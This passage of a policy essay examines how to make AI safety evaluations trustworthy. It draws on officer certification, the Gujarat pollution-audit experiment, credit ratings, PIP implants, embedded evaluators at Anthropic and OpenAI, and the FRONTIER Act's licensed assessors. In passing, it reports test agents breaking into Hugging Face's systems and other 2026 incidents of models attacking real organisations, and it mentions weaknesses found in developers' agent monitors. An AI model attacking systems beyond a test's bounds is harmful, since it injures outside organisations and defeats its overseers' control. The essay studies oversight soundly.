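The European Union gives a technical employee much more power. Every medicine manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, usually someone with a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and practical experience of testing medicines. The company cannot release a batch until this person certifies that it meets the law and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. Qualified Persons may rely on colleagues' work within a proper quality system, but they are responsible for the certificate, and the authorities can suspend them if they neglect their duties.

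The drug industry's Qualified Person is the closest existing model for a head of evaluations who can stop a release. The role combines knowledge with authority, and the signer risks their professional standing as well as their job. But a Qualified Person checks a batch against a written specification, such as the correct dose for a tablet, and no comparable specification exists for whether a hacking test was good enough. Rejecting one batch is also fairly ordinary for a drug company, whereas an AI developer might release only a few major models a year, with billions of dollars at stake in each, so the AI equivalent would face far greater pressure.

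### Do signatures change what companies do?

The closest thing to an experiment on officers' signatures took place in the summer of 2002, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top officers of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found essentially no stock market reaction to who certified and who didn't. Hirtle (2006), who studied only bank holding companies, found that their shares rose when their chief executives certified. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both measure investors' reactions to the signatures, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

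Studies of the accounts themselves are somewhat more encouraging. Lobo and Zhou (2006) compared companies' reports before and after the certification requirement and found more cautious accounting afterwards. Managers relied less on estimates that let them shift profit between periods. But the same law also created a new regulator for auditors and required checks on internal controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the signature.

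Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers manipulated accounting estimates less but did more to change the business itself to hit their targets, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The resulting accounts could still be accurate. If an AI developer's officers had to certify only that the score was reported accurately, the developer could similarly weaken the test. Any signature should therefore cover how the test was set up as well as the score.

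A once-famous study by Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) seemed to show that people cheat less when they sign an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. In their field experiment, car insurance customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, which would tend to raise their premiums.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included the original authors, ran six studies, including a large direct replication, and found no benefit from signing first. In 2021 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance experiment contained fabricated data, and the journal retracted the original paper. Even if the result had held up, it would not have supported requiring officers to sign safety filings, because it concerned where people sign, not whether a signature helps.

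The case for personal certification is modest. It may have made financial reporting somewhat more careful, alongside auditors and a regulator able to investigate. There is no comparable evidence from AI companies yet.

### Signers who know nothing and juniors who take the blame

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to face trial over a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud. His lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

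Whatever Scrushy knew, his acquittal shows how hard it can be to convict an executive who claims to have trusted the staff. A certificate that covers only the signer's knowledge can make this worse, because officers can lower their legal risk by reading less. A developer's chief executive who never opens the evaluation report can truthfully sign that they know of no errors in it. A signature rule should therefore require the officer to make reasonable inquiries and describe them, as SB 1047 would have done. For test results, the rule could at least require the officer to speak to the person who ran the tests and ask what the summary leaves out.

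Giving the signature to someone further down also carries a danger, because that person could be made a scapegoat. Mark Forkner was chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX and dealt with the US aviation regulator on pilot training. After two crashes killed 346 people, prosecutors charged him with misleading the regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him about changes to the software and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing had agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement, but prosecutors charged none of its senior executives.

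A head of evaluations could easily be held responsible for a result they signed, even though someone else set the launch date and the testing budget. Sub-certification helps a regulator trace an error, but it can also help executives shift blame to their subordinates, because each signature from below gives them another document to point to.

The simplest protection is to let junior staff sign only for what they did and saw. The company should pay their legal costs unless they lied, and they should be able to refuse to sign, or to sign with a written objection that goes to the regulator unedited. Under California's perjury law, anyone who wilfully gets another person to commit perjury faces the same punishment as that person. If a statute put the count under oath, a manager who pushed an engineer to swear to a false one would risk the same punishment as the engineer.

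Executives would also have to sign for the decisions that only they can make. Suppose the invented company's head of evaluations had asked for two more weeks and better tools, and the chief technology officer had refused because of the launch date. The head of evaluations would sign a statement that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs with basic tools and that they had asked to do more testing, and the chief technology officer would sign for the decision to refuse.

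## Can an auditor paid by the developer be trusted?

Auditors whom a company chooses and pays often report what the company wants. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on Indian factories, in which the same audit firms became much more truthful when someone else assigned and paid them and other inspectors re-checked their readings. Today's AI evaluators are in some ways better placed than those auditors. METR, the best known of them, relies mainly on donations and has published findings that developers must have disliked. But it still needs developers to give it access.

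### How an auditor comes to depend on its client

A developer decides which auditor to hire, how much to pay, what the auditor may see and whether to rehire them. The choice of auditor alone can bias the result, since honest firms disagree about how much elicitation is enough.

Access to the client's systems and records matters more in AI auditing than in most other auditing. An accountant can ask a client's bank to confirm a balance, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards off, and the test logs. A developer that disliked an auditor's questions could answer them slowly until launch.

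The hope of being invited back can influence an auditor even if nobody makes a threat. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who has worked on AI auditing laws, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is secondhand and may be true of only a few evaluators. But the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment leaned towards a client they had only imagined, so evaluators with real clients may do the same.

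Illinois's independence rules leave this pressure in place.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has had yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify any auditor who filed a false report. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

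Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that the audit rule covered. They randomly picked about half and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
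- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

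The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of these factories, without warning the auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of soot and dust readings from factory chimneys were within the legal limit, but repeat visits found that 59% were over it. Auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was complying.

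The reform cut that figure to about 5%. It didn't end false reporting, since auditors still recorded suspiciously many soot readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if those extreme readings are capped.

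Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the board's penalties. The board reserved the harshest, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Similarly, an honest audit of an AI developer would change little if nobody acted on it.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment measured only the combined effect of the reforms. Every factory in the reformed group got the assigned auditor, the central payment and the re-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately.

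There is limited evidence about which parts of the reform helped. Reported pollution had been falling slowly in the reformed group, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. Nothing similar happened in the comparison group. This suggests that the payments helped, although the researchers did not randomise their timing and something else might have changed that month. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped. Auditors became more accurate at factories outside the reform when one of their readings had recently been re-checked, perhaps because they realised that inspectors might visit those factories too.

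The researchers argue persuasively that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays auditors but the factory still chooses them, they have a reason to be lenient to win the work. If the board assigns auditors but nobody checks their work, a factory can offer a bribe. If their work is re-checked but the factory still chooses them, auditors can still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And if the board assigns auditors but the fee is too low, they cannot afford to take the measurements.

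Gujarat's old system already required auditors to have qualifications, rotated them every three years and threatened them with the loss of their licence, but they still made up numbers. A legislature that gave AI auditors only those three safeguards would be copying rules that had already failed in Gujarat.

The Gujarat findings may not carry over fully to AI. Honest inspectors with the same equipment should get similar soot readings, but honest evaluators may bring out quite different abilities in the same model. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, whereas there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so an assigned auditor would soon get the same client again. And many of Gujarat's auditors were fabricating data, which nobody has shown of AI evaluators. AI evaluators are more likely to be tempted to make generous judgements about elicitation than to fabricate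 data, and a re-check would catch that less reliably.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show that the same arrangement can fail even when the auditors are sophisticated and world famous. An agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades, but from the 1970s the big agencies increasingly charged the issuer, the party selling the bond.

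In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of home loans into bonds and needed top credit ratings to sell them. A bank could show a planned bond to several rating agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used. A few banks arranged a large share of these deals, so an agency stricter than its rivals risked losing a lot of business at once.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that grade in 2006.

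Conflict of interest wasn't the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, a mistake shared by many people with no fees at stake. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that fees mattered. Griffin and Tang found that, inside one agency, the team that monitored existing bonds judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose.

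Credit ratings stayed in demand partly because regulations required banks and other investors to use them. The same could happen with AI audits required by law, since developers would need the auditor's signature even if nobody learned anything from it.

Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle American government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Both settlements came several years after investors had lost their money.

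### The PIP breast implants

The rating agencies looked at the bonds they rated, but the certifier of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) approved its breast implants for more than a decade without examining one from the production line.

European law required makers of high-risk medical devices to hire a private certifier, called a notified body, and let them choose which one. PIP, a French breast implant maker, chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and design documents and inspected the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, and its staff hid the evidence before TÜV arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010 after reports of implants rupturing. Hundreds of thousands of women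 around the world had PIP implants.

The PIP case shows that a certifier can follow the agreed procedure, get paid and still miss what the public thinks the certificate covers. Nobody proved that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its fee, and TÜV said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that it could have caught the fraud by checking delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown what PIP was buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

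Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In another case in 2020, it accepted that a negligent certifier could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. French courts took even longer to decide. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest court reopened the question in 2018, and an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in 2021.

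Liability that takes eight years to establish is unlikely to make a certifier more careful in the short term. The EU's later medical device rules addressed the problem more directly by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of some devices.

An AI auditor could easily repeat TÜV's mistake. The public will read the auditor's signature as a statement about the model, even if the auditor examines only the developer's written procedures and the logs the developer hands over, on agreed dates. The Illinois law doesn't mention surprise visits.

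### Who pays AI evaluators, and what can they publish?

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does not need a developer's fee to survive, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and computing credits for its research.

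METR reviewed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 without payment. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine its internal records. The researchers found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which would have been hard to establish from outside. But they described the investigation as "brief" in their report, and they could do it only because OpenAI agreed.

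METR also reviews the same company repeatedly, and published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Its staff also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents and found new weaknesses at both companies. An evaluator trying to please developers would be unlikely to publish such findings. Still, readers can see only the criticisms that METR decided to make. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR at least tries to mark the conclusions that rest on evidence outsiders can't read, including five passages left out of the public version of Anthropic's report.

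An auditor can have social as well as financial ties to a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules that accountants must follow. That may be right, and funding the auditor through donations would not remove these ties. But most people who can evaluate frontier models have trained, worked or socialised with the people who build them, so a strict rule would exclude much of the available talent.

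Other evaluators do take developers' money. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in cash or by covering the cost of using its models. Payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it, but OpenAI didn't name them. It lists METR, Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive their developers) and Irregular (a commercial security firm) among the assessors that have published work after OpenAI reviewed it.

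The developer's review of what assessors publish is the more worrying part of the arrangement. The contract terms OpenAI published required assessors to get written approval before publishing. They also treated the outputs of unreleased models, and most of what an assessor learned from them, as the company's confidential information. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But if an assessor thought the invented network attack should have succeeded in 7 runs, where the developer's testers got 2, the developer might consider the higher number inaccurate. OpenAI might never use its approval power this way, but readers can't tell whether it has.

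A different conflict arises when a contractor audits a test that it helped to set up or run. It is a poor choice for the job because an honest report might have to describe its own errors. Irregular, for example, was involved in some of the incidents in 2026 in which models attacked real organisations while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. Its involvement is not evidence that Irregular or anyone else slanted a finding. The Securities and Exchange Commission's ban on auditors checking their own work would cover this case, and AI developers could adopt the same rule immediately.

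### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. The promises have since led to two rather different arrangements.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR had started work inside the company. It states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI are the easiest to compare.

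| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Response to removals | METR can say publicly that they go too far | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
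| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must bring in OpenAI first |

METR's terms are the better of the two for a reader who wants to trust the result. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or communications with lawyers, and they see details of model architecture only in some cases. The restriction on legal communications could keep METR from seeing the same privileged memos that a state investigator can't obtain.

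Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than METR. It sorts its evaluators into three tiers, with METR alone at the top, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Middle-tier evaluators can publish without approval, but those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who sees that an "independent evaluator" approved something would have to find out which tier that evaluator was in.

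Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges objected in September that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and METR's access still depends on an agreement with the company rather than on a law.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This rule protects the company from gossip, but it also means Apollo can publish an employee's unverified account only as a company statement. If an engineer mentioned the crashed eleventh run over lunch, Apollo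 could report it only by finding the log or getting OpenAI to attest to it.

Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz also thinks the promise is unmet, but is glad the programme exists and considers the four assessors good choices.

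The four firms don't all do the same job. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work may be very useful, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If that is right, Goodfire has shown some independence, but few regulators would want an auditor that the client had recently tried to buy.

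### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, between the promise and the November agreements. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the review of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI was really firing him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside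 safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, gave a different reason, saying that OpenAI had fired her over access to an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She wrote that she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

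OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The company told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside group. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside assessment, and it signed the four agreements the next month. METR declined to comment on the firings.

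Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and a company that holds dangerous technology does need rules about who shares what. But the effect on other employees may be much the same either way. An engineer who isn't sure what they're allowed to share will probably say less to an evaluator. Apollo must also bring in OpenAI before having a serious conversation with an unapproved employee, which won't encourage that engineer to say more.

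California's whistleblower rules offer limited help here because they don't cover reports to a private evaluator, even one the developer has invited in. A legislature that wants outside auditors to uncover problems could extend the rules to cover reports to them, with almost no drawbacks.

### Remedies and what they cost

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to use evaluators with full editorial control over their reports. This is probably the easiest remedy. The developer could still remove real secrets, as Anthropic can with METR, but it couldn't soften a conclusion. Editorial control carries some risk of leaks and unfair criticism. That risk has grown for OpenAI, which California's attorney general sued in November over the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others, so its lawyers have reason to read any draft report carefully.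 Editorial control also wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening the report without being asked.

The letter's signatories want several evaluators to have the same access as a company's own safety staff. If two teams test the same model, one can contradict the other, and a developer would find it harder to retaliate against both. But developers would have to brief more people and protect more copies of sensitive material. Evaluators also need to examine the same questions to check each other's findings. OpenAI's four assessors have largely separate assignments, so most questions will not get a second opinion.

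Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, to avoid repeating the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. With a fund, an evaluator's income would depend less on satisfying any one developer. Someone would have to decide how much each company pays and who gets the money, and if the developers made those decisions together, evaluators would still have to please them as a group. A fund also wouldn't change the fact that evaluators depend on developers for access even when they don't need their fees, as METR's position shows.

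Having a third party assign the auditor takes the choice away from the developer. The United States nearly tried this with credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board pick the agency for a structured bond's first rating. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might think the government stood behind the ratings. The final law ordered a study instead, and issuers still choose their rating agencies.

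AI developers can also object that an assigned auditor might be bad at keeping secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably refuse to hand an unreleased model to a firm with poor security. One compromise would be to assign auditors from a short list of firms that meet a security standard and let the developer reject one, with reasons.

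Rotating auditors is the most familiar remedy, but it looks like the weakest. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory auditor rotation when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it was not adopted. In a 2003 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, nearly all of the largest accounting firms expected rotation to raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%. A new AI evaluator would also have to learn the company's tools and past tests, and METR's later reviews of Anthropic presumably benefited from its earlier ones. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors honest, because an auditor who leaves one client still has to impress the next.

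Compulsory audits may also encourage box-ticking. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead about voluntary testing, which a company can stage to reassure the public. Evidence from Gujarat gives both views some support. The compulsory audits there were mostly for show until they were reformed, after which they remained compulsory and changed how the worst factories behaved.

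Re-checking gets less attention in the AI debate than any of these, although it was central to the Gujarat reform. A second team, unknown to the auditor in advance, could repeat a random sample of the tests behind an audit report. If the auditor had accepted the invented developer's 2 in 10 and the second team got 7 in 10 with a few more hours of work, the auditor would have to explain why it considered the elicitation adequate. The second team would need the same model and safeguards settings, and a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw. Re-checking would also have to allow for honest differences between testers, so a bonus formula as simple as Gujarat's would be unfair. But auditors who expected a re-check would have a reason to ask for better tools before they signed the report.

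## Should the government license the certifiers?

Licensing certifiers would help if the government also inspected their work and had enough of them that it could shut a bad one down. American accounting firms seem to have become more careful after a new regulator began inspecting them in 2003, although companies still choose and pay their own auditors. California's new laws create a registry and an official title for AI auditors, but no routine inspections. The federal FRONTIER Act would go further, but it would also shield licensed certifiers from nearly every lawsuit. Few organisations could do the work today under either scheme.

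### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in 2023. They argued that legislators lack the speed and technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that letting companies regulate themselves isn't safe. In their model, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which, so the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods.

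Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, promotes a version in which the private bodies are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, this version differs from the original in that developers choose whether to take part, and those that do gain some protection from liability. Another difference is that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could penalise a company and keep it as a client, while Fathom's IVOs could only refuse to certify it and would lose the income.

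Accident rates suit this model because cars crash often enough to count, but a government can't judge an IVO by counting AI catastrophes when the goal is to have none. It has to examine the IVO's work instead, which takes much of the expertise it wanted the IVO to provide.

### Two reviews under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would put IVOs into federal law. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two outside reviews. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the bodies that carry out the second review.

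| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's handling of risk adequate? |
| Developers covered (totals over three years) | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| Reviewer | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |
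| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Signer | Lead auditor | Lead assessment partner |

The sponsors based most of the compliance audit on the Illinois law. Their auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, but would check only whether the company followed its framework, not whether it had misled people about catastrophic risk.

For the invented filing, the compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the network attack when its framework said it would, while the IVO would judge whether the test was good and whether 50% was a sensible threshold.

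Unlike the state laws, the bill also defines acceptable risk. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. This gives the IVO a requirement to attest to, but a technical firm's expertise in hacking tests gives it no special authority to decide whether faster drug discovery is worth a small chance of mass death. The definition could also let a very useful model pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

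### What the lead partner signs

The IVO's lead assessment partner, or an equivalent officer, would sign each report to certify that:

- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the IVO was qualified to do the assessment;
- the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as the Under Secretary's regulations define them;
- the assessment followed the Under Secretary's rules.

The first item is demanding because it lacks the phrase "to the best of my knowledge", although the partner doesn't certify here that the model is safe. If the crashed eleventh run was material, a partner who left it out of the report would have signed a false certificate, even if nobody had told the partner about it.

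The partner's second signature comes closer to vouching for the model. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations. Within another week, the partner must sign an opinion on whether that response is enough to keep the risk acceptable.

The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If the developer objected to a finding, the government would already have the original wording. But the section on IVOs doesn't stop an IVO from showing its client an earlier draft, so the regulations would need to cover drafts. Officials could also demand the supporting materials, and the Under Secretary could review redactions in the public version.

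These reports would be more up to date than an annual audit. If an IVO decided one of its earlier findings no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplement. It would have at most 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

### Losing a licence

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after finding any of several faults, such as a misleading application, a loss of independence or obsolete methods. The most unusual ground is that models the IVO verified turned out to lack adequate precautions. An IVO could keep its licence in that case if it had spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

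Suppose an IVO accepts the invented developer's result of 2 in 10, and another team with better tools then gets 7 in 10. The IVO could lose its licence, though it would probably keep it if it had written that the elicitation was poor and asked for those tools. That risk gives IVOs a good reason to put doubts in writing, but a cautious IVO might list every doubt it could think of.

Someone has to discover the failure first. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the bill's wording seems to let a different IVO do it. Assessments ordered at random would work much like the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any.

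The independence test may be hard for anyone to pass. An IVO must show that it is independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", yet the developers it assesses would hire it and presumably pay it. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the bill, described its targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). European audit rules treat a client that supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An IVO with three clients paying equal fees would get 33% from each. The regulations would have to allow that dependence or require another source of money, such as a common fund.

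### Immunity

Hardly anyone could sue an IVO if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. An IVO that held a licence when it assessed the model would be immune from claims for the resulting losses under both federal and state law. It would keep that immunity even if the government later revoked its licence for bad work.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious and very serious risk. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, but they could not demand documents until the IVO has had a chance to get the case dismissed.

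A merely careless IVO would therefore owe nothing, and neither would a dishonest one if the damage was only to property. If hackers used a model to cause $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone, their victims couldn't sue the IVO even if it had lied. The section also bans knowing misrepresentations by IVOs, but it sets fines only for developers. The partner could still face prosecution under the general federal law against lying to the government, and the IVO could lose its licence.

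There is a reasonable case for some immunity. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, which is more than most evaluation firms could pay for. Insurers have no past claims on which to base their prices. Without protection, serious firms might leave the work to companies with few assets. Victims wouldn't get much from those companies either, and the IVO's immunity doesn't cover the developer, which has far more money.

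That argument supports a limit on liability better than near-total immunity. Investors can sue American accounting firms, which still audit public companies. Germany caps what auditors owe for ordinary negligence. A similar cap would still expose an AI certifier to financial loss, and a lawsuit would reveal its working papers. Firms may well refuse to certify without protection for honest mistakes, but that protection doesn't need to cover deliberate lies.

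### Where the bill stands

In September 2026 the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a larger package in December. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote the same month. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

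OpenAI supports the independent assessments but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan's office told Saxena that the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it did, the states would lose some protection against false statements, because their bans seem to cover anything a developer says publicly about catastrophic risk, while the federal ban covers only knowingly false statements in a transparency report.

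### California's registry and its voluntary tier

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one.

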